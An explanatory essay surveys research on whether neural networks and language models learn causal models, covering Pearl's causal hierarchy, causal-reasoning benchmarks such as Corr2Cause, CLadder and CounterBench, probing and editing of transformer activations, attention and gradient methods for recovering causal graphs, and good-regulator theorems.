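A theorem supports Pearl's argument. In the fertiliser example, two models with opposite arrows fitted the same observations but predicted different effects of interventions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) shows that almost every causal model has counterparts like this. Suppose we know everything about a system at one level of the hierarchy, such as the full distribution of its observations. If every model that fits this knowledge gives the same answers at the next level up, the higher level "collapses" to the lower one. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the models for which this happens have measure zero. Roughly, a causal model picked at random has no chance of being one of them.

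Suppose half of a school's students take an extra course, and 80% of those who take it pass the exam. This isn't enough to determine how many would pass if everyone had to take the course. The students who took it and passed make up 40% of the school, but the records don't show how the other half would have done with it. Anywhere from none to all of them might have passed, so the overall pass rate could be anything from 40% to 90%.

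The width of that range is the share of students who didn't take the course. If we ask instead what would happen if nobody took it, the width is the share who did. The two shares add up to one, so we can never use the records to answer both questions exactly, however many students they cover. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves more generally that interventional facts never follow from observational ones without assumptions. In some special systems, however, experiments do determine all the counterfactuals.

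Larger networks have the same limitation. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) showed that causal models built from neural networks can match a very wide range of structural causal models at all three levels, and that the hierarchy theorem applies to them too. So a network could contain the right causal model, but observational data would not single it out. Extra assumptions can resolve this ambiguity, but the data can't confirm those assumptions.

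### Causal parrots

Language models nevertheless answer many causal questions correctly. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that the models do this by repeating causal claims from their training text. A person could learn that higher altitude lowers the temperature by collecting measurements from many places and inferring the direction of the effect with the help of assumptions. Language models instead learn it from text that already states the conclusion, such as a Wikipedia article.

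Zečević and colleagues also use the example of chocolate and Nobel prizes. Countries that eat more chocolate have more laureates per person, with a correlation of 0.79, probably because wealth increases both. The figures for chocolate and prizes alone can't show this, but a model trained on articles that explain the correlation can repeat the explanation.

"Causal Parrots" describes a "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem, because the causal assumptions that the theorem requires are written in the training data. It formalizes this with a structural causal model whose variables are causal facts about other systems. In text produced this way, "altitude" and "lowers the temperature" occur together like any other phrases, so a language model can learn the connection by association. It will also learn false causal statements if people write them often enough, which would explain why language models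 answer some causal questions correctly and others incorrectly.

The abstract of *Causal Parrots* states that language models "cannot be causal", but its explanation of their successes is a conjecture. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence for that conjecture. It tested four models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, on causal questions drawn from texts of different ages. The models did worse the more recent the texts were, as would be expected if they were recalling their training data, although the newer questions may also have been harder.

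A parrot in this sense can repeat that altitude lowers the temperature, but it can't answer causal questions about a system that wasn't explained in its training text. A fair test therefore needs new systems whose causal structure doesn't appear in that text.

### A network trained on made-up experiments

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, ran such a test. They accept the hierarchy theorem but deny that a language model's training data are merely observational. A model reads passively, but the text describes interventions and their results. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, for example, Alice eats a cake and grows. Before eating it, she works out what she will do if she grows and what she will do if she shrinks. According to Butkus (2025), Pearl has acknowledged that text contains causal information but still thinks language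 models only recite it.

For the experiment, Butkus and Kriegeskorte generated text in a made-up language about systems with four variables, each computed as

Vⱼ = wⱼⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼVᵢ + Uⱼ

where the sum runs over the variables that come before Vⱼ, and Uⱼ is noise. Each wᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from Vᵢ to Vⱼ, and wⱼⱼ is a constant. There are six possible arrows and four constants, and each can be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different causal models. A four-letter index names each one, such as "ARTQ" for number 12,002.

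The training text contained two types of string. A data string gives a model's index, interventions on up to two variables, and values sampled from the resulting system. An inference string gives the index, one or two observations, and up to two interventions, followed by the exact counterfactual mean and standard deviation of each variable.

To see what an inference string requires, take a model in which V₁ is pure noise and V₂ = V₁ + U₂. Suppose V₂ was 1, and we want to know what it would have been if V₁ had been −2. V₁ and the noise term U₂ add up to 1 and are equally variable, so our best estimate for each is 0.5. Keeping U₂ at 0.5 and setting V₁ to −2 gives a counterfactual mean of −1.5. The same intervention without the observation would give a mean of −2. The strings include a standard deviation because we are still uncertain how the noise was divided.

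Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token of these strings. For 1,000 of the causal models, the training text contained only data strings, so the network couldn't have memorised counterfactual answers about them. To answer counterfactuals about these models, it had to infer each one from samples and apply a method it had learned from the others.

It did this almost perfectly. On the 1,000 models without inference strings, the mean error of its predicted averages was 0.016, compared with 2.237 for always guessing the overall average. On the models with both types of string, the error was 0.017. Numbers in the language come in steps of 0.1, so a mean error of 0.016 is equivalent to being off by one step on about one answer in six.

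### Reading and editing the network's causal model

Butkus and Kriegeskorte then trained linear probes to read the ten weights from the activations at the last letter of the index, before the network had received any question. They tested the probes on 1,000 causal models left out of the probes' training. These were the best accuracies at any layer, where guessing would score 33%:

| Variable | Arrow from V₁ | Arrow from V₂ | Arrow from V₃ | Constant |
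|---|---|---|---|---|
| V₁ | – | – | – | 100% |
| V₂ | 76% | – | – | 70% |
| V₃ | 67% | 77% | – | 56% |
| V₄ | 65% | 66% | 69% | 50% |

The network couldn't answer so accurately without access to all ten weights. It may store many of them in a form that a linear probe can't decode well, or compute them only after it receives the question. It may instead store averages and total effects rather than individual arrows, which is consistent with the pattern in the last column. The average of V₁ is its constant, but the average of V₄ also depends on every variable and arrow that leads to it. The constants would therefore become harder to decode with each variable from V₁ to V₄, as they do here. Such a network could answer many questions about interventions without storing the causal graph itself.

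The editing experiment gives more direct evidence. In one example, Butkus and Kriegeskorte asked the network what would have happened if V₃ had been 0.9, given that V₁ was −0.8 and V₄ was −0.3. The true model had no arrow from V₁ to V₂. They adjusted the activations in layer 3 step by step until the probe decoded one of strength 1. The network's predictions moved to the values they had calculated for a system with that extra arrow.

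This is the same kind of edit that changed the board in Othello-GPT, applied to a causal link instead of a disc. The example comes from a short conference version of the paper, and Butkus refers readers to the full version for more quantitative results. Probes in layer 3 identified this arrow only 40% of the time, so even a weak probe can apparently find a direction that the network uses.

### What the experiment does to Pearl's argument

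The result doesn't contradict the hierarchy theorem, because the data strings describe interventions. The network also learned from the inference strings how counterfactuals work in this family of systems, and the same rules held for the 1,000 models that had no inference strings. The training text in effect supplied the assumptions. The experiment does refute the stronger claim that training on next-token prediction can never produce an internal causal model. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that prediction "may be sufficient" for such models to emerge.

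The task also avoids the hardest part of finding causes, working out their direction. In all 59,049 models, arrows run from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones, so the network only has to learn this order once. With a known order and independent noise, the ambiguity in the fertiliser example can't arise, and even observational data would be enough to recover the weights by ordinary regression of each variable on the earlier ones.

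Researchers gave leading large language models the results of a limited set of experiments and asked them to write out a structural causal model. The models found parts of the graph, but their predictions for new experiments became much less accurate when the researchers hid the order of the variables.

Over 300 rounds of training, the network received about 3,000 data strings for each held-out causal model, all labelled with that model's four-letter index. It could not be given a few results from an unlabelled system and used to infer the causes. The interventions were also random, unlike most actions described in ordinary text. People take painkillers because they have headaches, so a model trained on many accounts of this could mistake headaches for an effect of painkillers.

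### Counterfactuals worked out from the prompt

A different group removed the index in 2025. They gave their transformers a list of pairs (x, y) that followed y = βx + u, with a new slope β for each sequence and different noise u for each pair. The prompt then identified one of these pairs, and the transformers had to predict what its y would have been with a different x.

This is like the earlier question about how much a plant would have grown with more fertiliser, except that the network first has to estimate the slope from the other pairs. The answer is

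y′ = y + β(x′ − x)

so the network never has to compute the noise explicitly. It can look up the original pair and shift it. The transformers learned to do this, and depth, attention and varied training data all helped.

The order of the pairs doesn't matter. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti implies that sequences with this property behave as if someone had drawn a hidden setting and then used it to generate each item independently. Here that setting is the slope. To predict well, a network has to update its estimate of the slope as the pairs arrive, much as a walker updates a belief about which room it is in. This experiment shows that a transformer can learn a new causal rule from a prompt, but the rule has only one cause and one effect, and the causal direction is again fixed in advance.

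Other small transformers have learned about hidden causes from prediction alone. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) trained 45 two-layer networks and found that they followed the dependencies in the true graph. For example, once a parent variable is known, its children stop providing information about one another. Math and Lienhart, in *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, argue that sequence models learn such conditional independences in general. But conditional independences are facts about observations, and different causal graphs can share the same ones.

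### From correlation to causation in Corr2Cause

*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Zhijing Jin, 2024) describes two companion benchmarks, Corr2Cause and CLadder. Corr2Cause tests whether a model can tell which causal relations follow from a list of correlations and independences among variables. Each of its more than 200,000 items gives such a list and proposes a causal relation, and the model has to judge whether that relation holds in every graph that fits the list.

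Suppose A and B are each correlated with C but independent of each other. If there are no hidden variables, A must directly cause C. A and B would be correlated if they were linked in a chain through C or if C caused both, so the arrows must run from A and B into C. If A and B are instead correlated but become independent once we know C, three graphs fit: A → C → B, A ← C ← B and A ← C → B. A causes C only in the first, so in this case the correlations don't determine whether A causes C.

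About 85% of the proposed relations are false, so a model that labels every relation false would be right about 85% of the time. Researchers therefore report F1, which combines the share of relations labeled true that are true with the share of true relations the model finds. Jin tested 17 language models on the benchmark and found they did little better than guessing. RoBERTa reached an F1 of 95 after training on the benchmark, but its score fell to 55 when the researchers paraphrased the questions. Renaming the variables lowered a fine-tuned GPT-3's score from 86 to 47.

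Reasoning models later did much better without any such training. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, report an F1 of 29 for GPT-4, 65 for DeepSeek-R1 and 66 for OpenAI's o3-mini, compared with 20 for random guessing. They also split the task into four prompts:

- Start with a link between every pair of variables, and remove it if the pair is independent or becomes independent once other variables are known.
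- Find the places where two unlinked variables both point into a third.
- Orient as many of the remaining links as possible without creating loops or new places of that kind.
- Check whether the proposed relation holds in every graph that is left.

With these prompts, o3-mini's score rose to 84. It made almost no errors in the first two stages and most of its errors in the last. The steps come from the PC algorithm, a standard method that even the single prompt told the models to use, so the scores measure how well the models carry out a known procedure.

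### CLadder and its shortcuts

CLadder uses causal graphs to create yes-or-no questions at all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. A typical question describes a graph in words, gives some probabilities and asks whether an action would make an outcome more likely.

Suppose, for instance, that the severity of a disease affects both who gets a drug and who recovers. Half of the patients are severe cases. Doctors give the drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones, and recovery rates are as follows:

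| Patients | With the drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 80% |
| Severe | 40% | 30% |
| All, as observed | 45% | 75% |
| All, if everyone or no one got it | 65% | 55% |

The drug appears harmful in the third row because most of the people who took it were severely ill. To answer the causal question, we have to average the rates for mild and severe patients according to how common each group is in the whole population, not among those who took the drug:

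P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

where the sum runs over the values z of severity. This gives 65% with the drug and 55% without it, so the drug helps. The formula is right only because severity is a common cause. If the drug acted by changing the severity, averaging this way would remove part of its effect, so a correct reasoner has to know the graph.

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored 55.5% on newly generated CLadder questions, GPT-4 scored 71.0%, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on scored 94.7%. To prevent models from relying on what they have read, the benchmark includes some questions that contradict common sense and others that use invented words, such as "zory" and "qixy". GPT-5.5 did equally well on both kinds, which is evidence that it was not reciting causal facts.

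The model could still have been using shortcuts. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features such as the first two probabilities in a question and whether it contained the word "increase". The classifier was right 87% of the time. Comparing the first two probabilities is enough to answer most questions about the average effect of an action, because the benchmark rarely includes reversals like the one in the drug example. For one type of question, the wording alone determines the answer.

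Clarke and colleagues also deleted the background and the description of the causal graph, without which the questions have no definite answer. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they deleted probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Small changes sometimes affected accuracy more than these deletions. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but it was wrong nearly every time when "hard" was removed from "hard-working".

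They think the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of the benchmark in their training data. Open models that started out close to chance exceeded 94% after training on 16,000 examples, so the patterns can be learned. But the deletions don't prove that the best models don't use the graph when it is included, because a capable model might infer the missing graph from the probabilities in the question. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) also found that training a 14-billion-parameter model on a different set of causal questions improved its results on CLadder and three other benchmarks. That improvement is harder to attribute to the quirks of a single benchmark.

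### Counterfactuals about invented things

Another benchmark, *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), has 1,200 counterfactual questions about invented things, half with the answer yes and half with the answer no. In a shortened example, Ziklo causes Trune, Trune causes Kelp, and the question is whether Kelp would occur without Ziklo. The real questions involve five to nine events, some of which need two causes together. Two doctoral students who specialised in causal inference got 97.75% of a sample right, but took four hours to answer 200 questions.

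Clarke and colleagues ran the same models on both benchmarks:

| Model | CLadder | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 52.1% |
| Random forest on surface features | 86.8% | 79.1% |

They take the second column as a sign that the models' skill on CLadder doesn't generalise. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' results for older models. GPT-4o scored 52.8% with a plain prompt, 75.8% when told to reason through the causal graph in steps, and 89.4% when given a more detailed procedure that included checking its work. It would be surprising if GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning on, couldn't do the same.

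The prompt is a more likely cause, since Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers. A model also scores exactly 50% if it gives the same answer every time, as GPT-4o mini did on four of the five question types in Chen and colleagues' tests. In CounterBench, "Ziklo causes Trune" means that Trune happens only if Ziklo does, whereas in ordinary English Trune could have other causes. A model that interprets the questions in the ordinary way might give them all the same answer. The random forest scored 79.1%, so CounterBench has exploitable patterns of its own, and a high score there wouldn't prove much either.

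Newer benchmarks require more than yes-or-no answers. *CausalDS* (2026) tests data-analysis agents on causal problems. GPT-6 had pass rates of 96.1% and 90.4% on its two sets of tasks, up from 81.0% and 69.0% for GPT-5.5. In *CausalGame* (2026), which tests agents in games, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 68.6 and GPT-5.5 58.4. Anticipating shifts in the environment is one of the main reasons for wanting a causal model, but on one version of a game with such a shift, several models from different developers all scored between 31 and 34.

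### What a correct answer can reveal

A model can answer a causal question correctly by recalling a statement, using a shortcut, following a procedure in its written output, or using a causal model in its activations. Asking about invented variables rules out recall, and comparing the model with a simple classifier suggests how accurate shortcuts alone could make it.

The written procedure is harder to distinguish from an internal causal model. On Corr2Cause, o3-mini used about 4,000 tokens per question with a single prompt and about 11,000 with four. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar found that another reasoning model repeatedly revisited individual links as it wrote. As with mazes, such a model can build the graph in its written reasoning, so it needs to work out only one small step at a time. Without written reasoning, it would have to keep the graph in its activations, but GPT-5.6 Sol's CLadder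 score then drops to 84.4%, slightly below the random forest's.

None of these benchmarks measures activations, so they can't show whether a language model contains anything like the four-variable models that Butkus and Kriegeskorte edited. A comparable edit would reverse one arrow in the model's representation of some system, for example from "fertiliser causes growth" to "growth causes fertiliser". If the model uses a causal graph, its answers about interventions should change, while its answers about which plants tend to be tall should stay the same. An edit that only weakened the association between the two words would probably change both.

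## Reading a causal graph from attention and gradients

Butkus and Kriegeskorte decoded causal arrows from a network's activations, while other researchers look for them in a transformer's attention. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and these weights add up to one. In a four-token text, the fourth token might draw 70% of its information from the second token, 20% from the first and 5% each from the third and itself. With a row for each token, the weights form a table that looks like a graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each arrow between two nodes and a 0 everywhere else. No token can draw on later ones, so all the arrows point forward in time.

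The resemblance between an attention table and a causal graph may be superficial. A large model has many heads, it computes new attention weights for every text, and a token with a high weight may have little effect on the output. But in one simple setting, researchers have proved that training turns the attention table into the causal graph of the data.

### A theorem about hidden parents

In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) studied sequences in which each token depends on at most one earlier token, its parent. Parents are in the same positions in every sequence, but the network isn't given those positions. The rule that links parents to children changes between sequences, so an A might usually lead to a B in one and a C in another. The last token is random, and the network has to predict what its child would be. It must therefore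 infer the current rule from the earlier tokens, which requires identifying which tokens are parents of which.

Two attention layers are enough to predict the next token. In the first, each token attends to its parent and copies the parent's value. In the second, the last token attends to every token whose parent has the same value as the last token, and averages them. If the last token is an A, and the children of earlier As were B, B and C, the network predicts B with probability 2/3. When every token's parent is the token just before it, this is the induction circuit that lets language models copy earlier steps of a walk.

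Nichani and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds this solution. The gradient for the first layer gives each earlier token a score. For the true parent, the score equals a measure of dependence called the chi-squared mutual information,

Σ P(a, b)² / (P(a)P(b)) − 1

where the sum runs over the possible values a of the parent and b of the child. It is zero if the two are independent. No other token can score as high, because of a result called the data processing inequality: a token connected to the child only through the parent can't carry more information about the child than the parent does. Attention to the parent therefore grows fastest, until it takes up nearly the whole row.

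The proof requires long sequences and a graph made of one or more trees. It also uses a simplified transformer in which most weights stay fixed and the first layer finishes training before the second starts. In experiments, Nichani and colleagues trained all the weights of two-layer attention-only networks, and the first layer still converged to the graph.

### A four-token example

Suppose token 1 is the parent of tokens 2 and 3, and token 2 is the parent of token 4. Each token is an A or a B. In half of the sequences, a child repeats its parent's letter 90% of the time, and in the other half it has the opposite letter 90% of the time. The theorem needs long sequences, so imagine that each sequence contains many separate groups of four tokens with this same graph.

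In a sequence where children repeat, a parent and child are AA or BB with probability 0.45 each, and AB or BA with probability 0.05 each. The formula gives (2 × 0.45² + 2 × 0.05²)/0.25 − 1 = 0.64, and it gives the same value where children switch. These are all the scores within a group:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 2 attends to | 0.64 | 0 | – | – |
| Token 3 attends to | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | – |
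| Token 4 attends to | 0 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0 |

Token 4 depends on token 1, but the score for that pair is zero. The tokens are two steps apart, and two switches cancel out, so their letters usually match under either rule. A network that used only this pair would infer that children repeat, which is wrong half the time. Token 3 is three steps from token 4, so their letters reflect the rule, but less reliably than those of a parent and child.

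Attention weights must add up to one, so a token's attention score rises only if its value in the table is above the row's average, weighted by current attention. If we leave out the other groups, the average for token 4 starts at 0.26, and the scores of tokens 2 and 3 both rise. As attention shifts to token 2, the average rises past 0.41 and token 3 loses what it had gained. In the end, the network's attention table has nearly 1 in place of each 0.64 and nearly 0 in place of the other entries. Tokens with no parent, such as token 1, keep spreading their attention evenly over everything before them.

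### Several parents and changing graphs

If tokens have several parents, the graph is no longer a tree, and one head can't copy each parent separately. Nichani and colleagues constructed a transformer with one first-layer head per parent, and networks they trained on graphs with two or three parents per token learned the same arrangement. They did not prove that training always finds this arrangement. A proof would have to show how heads that start with the same role come to copy different parents.

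The theorem also assumes a single graph, which the network learns slowly and stores in its weights. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) samples a new graph for every prompt. Each prompt contains several example sequences that follow that graph, and then a new sequence to predict. The network has to find each token's parent from the examples, but the rule linking parents to children stays the same throughout training.

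The best method weighs each candidate parent by how well it explains the examples. Suppose children repeat their parent's letter 90% of the time and a token has two candidate parents. In three examples, the first candidate matches the token every time and the second matches it twice. The odds are 0.9³ to 0.9² × 0.1, or 9 to 1, so the first candidate should get 90% of the attention. Wei and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can compute these weights, and the networks they trained came close to them. In this task, attention amounts to probabilities over possible graphs. But the task is designed so that each token has only one parent, which always comes earlier.

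### Attention as a linear causal model

In both of these experiments, the researchers knew the graph because they had used it to generate the data. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, tried to extract graphs from networks trained on real games. They start from a linear structural causal model, X = GX + U, where G contains the strengths of the arrows and U is the noise. Solving for X gives

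X = (I − G)⁻¹U = (I + G + G² + …)U

where G contains the direct effects, G² the effects along two arrows, and so on. An attention layer computes Z = AV, where A is the attention table and V contains the vectors that the tokens pass on. Rohekar and colleagues treat V as the noise. After dividing each row of A by the weight the token gives itself, they treat the result as (I − G)⁻¹.

On this reading, an attention weight reflects a token's total influence through every path. Suppose token 1 affects token 2 with strength 0.5, and token 2 affects token 3 with strength 0.5. The third row of (I − G)⁻¹ is then 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which corresponds to attention weights of about 14%, 29% and 57%. Token 3 attends to token 1 even though no arrow connects them. To remove such indirect links, the method computes the correlations that the table implies and tests for conditional independence. Tokens 1 and 3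 are independent once token 2 is known, so the method leaves out the arrow between them.

They also compute a confidence score, which measures how clear-cut the tests are. If two tokens are independent, the p-value of a test is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and if they are dependent, it tends to be close to 0. The score is the entropy, or spread, of the p-values that indicate independence minus the entropy of those that indicate dependence.

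Rohekar and colleagues applied this method to a version of Othello-GPT trained on about 132,000 real games, and to a chess model trained on 2.9 million. They tested both on random legal games, which look very different from games people play to win. In one Othello opening, the extracted graph had an arrow from Black's first move to Black's second, which the first had made legal, but no arrow from Black's first move to White's reply.

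In both games, the networks were more likely to choose a legal move when the confidence score was high. For Othello sequences of 15 to 22 moves, the score was significantly higher before legal moves than before illegal ones. With raw attention weights alone, the difference was significant at only one length, so the conditional tests do add information. Removing the heads with the lowest scores also did less damage than removing those with the highest.

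This doesn't show that the networks use a causal graph to choose moves. A confusing position could produce both blurred attention and illegal moves, and the heads with high scores might just contribute more to the output. The comparison with a causal model is also partly a matter of definition. It treats the vectors in V as independent noise, which they are unlikely to be because earlier layers have already mixed information between tokens. Rohekar and colleagues say that their reading of attention supports only association, the lowest level of Pearl's hierarchy.

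### Gradients of a forecaster

In 1969, the economist Clive Granger proposed a notion of cause based on prediction. One time series Granger-causes another if the past of the first helps predict the second beyond what the second's own past does. We can infer the effects of interventions from this relationship only under further assumptions.

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, set out assumptions under which a good forecaster reveals the causal graph. They measure how sensitive the forecast for variable i is to variable j, ℓ steps earlier:

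H = E[(∂ log p(xᵢ,ₜ | past) / ∂xⱼ,ₜ₋ℓ)²]

If the noise follows a bell curve of constant width, H is proportional to the average squared slope of the forecast. For example, if the true equation is Yₜ = 0.8Xₜ₋₁ + noise, the squared slope is 0.64 for X one step earlier and zero for every other input. The theorem states that H is above zero exactly when there is an arrow, provided that:

- hidden variables don't create any dependence between a variable and the past values that are not its direct causes;
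- no variable affects another within the same time step;
- the network sees far enough back to include every direct cause;
- no effects cancel out exactly.

Wang and colleagues use gradients because attention is unreliable in deep networks, where each token's vector soon contains information from many other tokens. In their experiments, attention gave fairly accurate graphs for one-layer transformers but revealed little in deeper ones.

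They tested the method on simulated series of 50,000 to a million time steps, using F1 to score the recovered arrows:

| How causes affect the next step | Transformer | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Curves that only rise or only fall | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| A mixture of such curves and bent lines | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Small neural networks, noise added afterwards | 0.64 | 0.59 |
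| Small neural networks, noise as an input | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The transformer did well compared with other methods, but it still made many mistakes on nonlinear data. On a linear series divided into ten segments with different graphs, F1 was only 0.25 even with a million steps.

F1 also fell from 0.95 to 0.60 when the simulations included ten hidden variables. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to false links that hidden variables create, but it seems to come simply from the fixed number of arrows the method kept. It kept three for each of ten variables, or 30 in total, while the number of true arrows fell from about 27 to about 13. The transformer found all of the true arrows, so the other 17 or so had to be wrong. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how badly hidden causes mislead the network.

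The paper's title also overstates the role of transformers, because the theorem applies to any model that predicts well enough. A plain two-layer network beat the transformer on two of three benchmark datasets, which were based on air quality, traffic and medical records. Chronos-2, a large pretrained forecaster, predicted new linear series well but recovered their graphs less accurately until the researchers trained it further.

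### An apparent recovery that failed its controls

Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) began with a similar hope in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*. They trained Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, to predict the next step of a time series, then multiplied its output weights by its input weights and read the product as a table of the arrows in a causal graph. The table seemed to match the true graph. In all 12 configurations they tried, adding data from interventions seemed to help Mamba more than it helped lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero (p < 0.00001).

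They then added controls and scored graphs by AUROC, the chance that a true arrow ranks above a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A linear network of matched size did at least as well as Mamba on all six synthetic datasets, so the recovery did not depend on Mamba's design. On another benchmark with 20 variables, lasso scored 0.98 and the network 0.73. On Lorenz-96, a standard simulation with a known graph, a Granger test scored 0.979 and Mamba 0.722.

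The runs with interventions also had more data, and about 60% of their advantage disappeared when Lade and colleagues compared datasets of equal size. The rest nearly vanished when they held variables at a constant value instead of giving them a new random value at each step. I think this second control hurts the case for interventions less than it seems to, because randomised trials are informative thanks to random variation, and a method can learn little from a constant variable. The final control is harder to answer, because with 30 variables the same random interventions raised the Granger test's score by 0.095, while the network gained at most 0.054 at any size.

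The network still did better in three narrower respects. In one configuration with mildly nonlinear data, it beat the best linear method by an average of 0.121. It also gained about 0.07 more than lasso from extra observational data on the larger systems, and it was more robust when random interventions overwrote some of the values it had to predict. Lade and colleagues don't recommend using the network to find causes.

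The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Lade and colleagues multiplied two weight matrices and ignored the network's operations between them, whereas Wang and colleagues followed gradients through the whole network. Lade and colleagues also used short series of at most 1,893 steps, and when they compared forecasts, their network always predicted worse than the best simple method. The theorem gives no guarantee for a network that forecasts poorly. The controls would still be worth running on any method of this kind, since linear regression alone may be enough to match the true graph closely.

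### Time order, hidden causes and interventions

All of these methods set the direction of the arrows by assuming that causes come before their effects. The chi-squared formula gives the same value when parent and child are swapped, so it can show that two tokens are connected but not which depends on the other. The assumption about time is reasonable for a physical system measured often enough. If an effect takes a day and measurements are monthly, however, cause and effect fall into the same time step and their order is lost.

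Time order doesn't help with hidden common causes. In the barometer example, a forecaster with no direct record of air pressure makes better forecasts by using the falling reading, so the gradient is large and the graph has an arrow from the barometer to the storm. More data would only make the arrow look more certain. Wang and colleagues checked their gradients by shifting each input and measuring how much the forecast changed. The two agreed closely, but these were interventions on the forecaster rather than on the weather.

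The barometer arrow is useful to someone who only wants a forecast. *Causal Local States* (2026) makes this point about networks of interacting variables. Causal-discovery algorithms are designed to filter out the effects of hidden common causes, although those effects can improve predictions. They also count every wrong arrow equally, although some hardly affect a forecast. With limited data, the best graph for prediction may therefore differ from the causal one. Wang and colleagues suggest using the forecaster's graph as a starting point for an algorithm that allows for hidden causes, which improved results in their simulations.

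In *Models with a Cause*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026) proved that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from ordered tokens, such as those in text, if the usual causal assumptions hold. They also trained transformers on synthetic sequences from mixtures of Markov chains, in which each token depends on the one before. The transformers learned the conditional independences that such algorithms rely on. They also learned that sequences with the same first token and the same transitions, such as AABA and ABAA, are equally likely. They ranked the probabilities correctly but did not match the exact values.

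Ordinary text is less likely to meet those assumptions, because what the writer wants to say influences nearly every word but is not itself a token. Even a correct graph of the tokens would show how the text was produced, not what caused the events it describes. In Othello, the tokens follow the order of the moves, but a sentence can mention an effect before its cause, as in "the street was wet because it had rained". A graph whose arrows only point from earlier tokens to later ones could not include an arrow from the rain to the wet street.

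## Proofs that capable agents must contain a model of their environment

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that any capable agent, whatever its design, must contain a model of its environment. Probes, edits and gradients can't establish this, because they can reveal a model only in the network being studied. The proofs mostly concern only an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action given its goal and what it has observed.

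### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). Conant and Ashby consider a regulator, such as a thermostat, that responds to events in a system, such as changes in the weather. The event and the response together determine an outcome, such as the temperature of a room. They define regulation as successful if the outcome's entropy, or unpredictability, is as low as possible.

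Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest successful regulator always responds to the same event in the same way, where a successful regulator is one that makes outcomes as predictable as possible. Suppose a thermostat's response to a cold night sometimes leaves the room at 20°C and sometimes at 21°C. The room's temperature would be more predictable if the thermostat always produced whichever of the two is more common overall. All of a successful regulator's responses to one event must therefore have the same outcome, so the simplest one needs only one response to each event.

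Conant and Ashby call any such rule from events to responses a model, which is much less than their title suggests. For example, if a room has a shutter that keeps out all weather, the regulator can always leave it closed. This rule satisfies the theorem but contains no information about the weather. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* quotes John Wentworth's view that Conant and Ashby's paper may have the "most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics.

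In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth considered a regulator that has to condense its observations into a summary before it learns which goal it will face. If the range of possible goals is wide enough, the summary has to contain the probabilities of the system's possible states. Artificial-life researchers, however, have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. Partly for this reason, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues took a different approach in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025). They showed that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having a model, which is weaker than showing that the regulator has learned one.

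### Agents that cope with changes to their environment

Richens and Everitt (2024) describe their theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. It concerns an agent that makes good decisions even after its environment changes. They measure the agent's regret, which is how far its expected score falls below the best possible one. The main assumptions are:

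- The decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the score, just as a forecast doesn't affect the weather.
- No single policy is best for every set of probabilities the environment might have.
- The researcher knows the scoring rule, and the agent knows what has changed.
- The agent has low regret after any intervention that alters variables without reference to one another, such as fixing one or shifting it by a constant, and after any random mixture of these.

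If the agent's regret is zero, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences its score, including variables it can't observe, except in cases that have measure zero. One such case is a variable that affects how much the score varies but not its average, so changing it never changes the best decision. If the regret is small but not zero, the decisions determine an approximate model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may lack arrows for weak effects. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make low-regret decisions after such changes.

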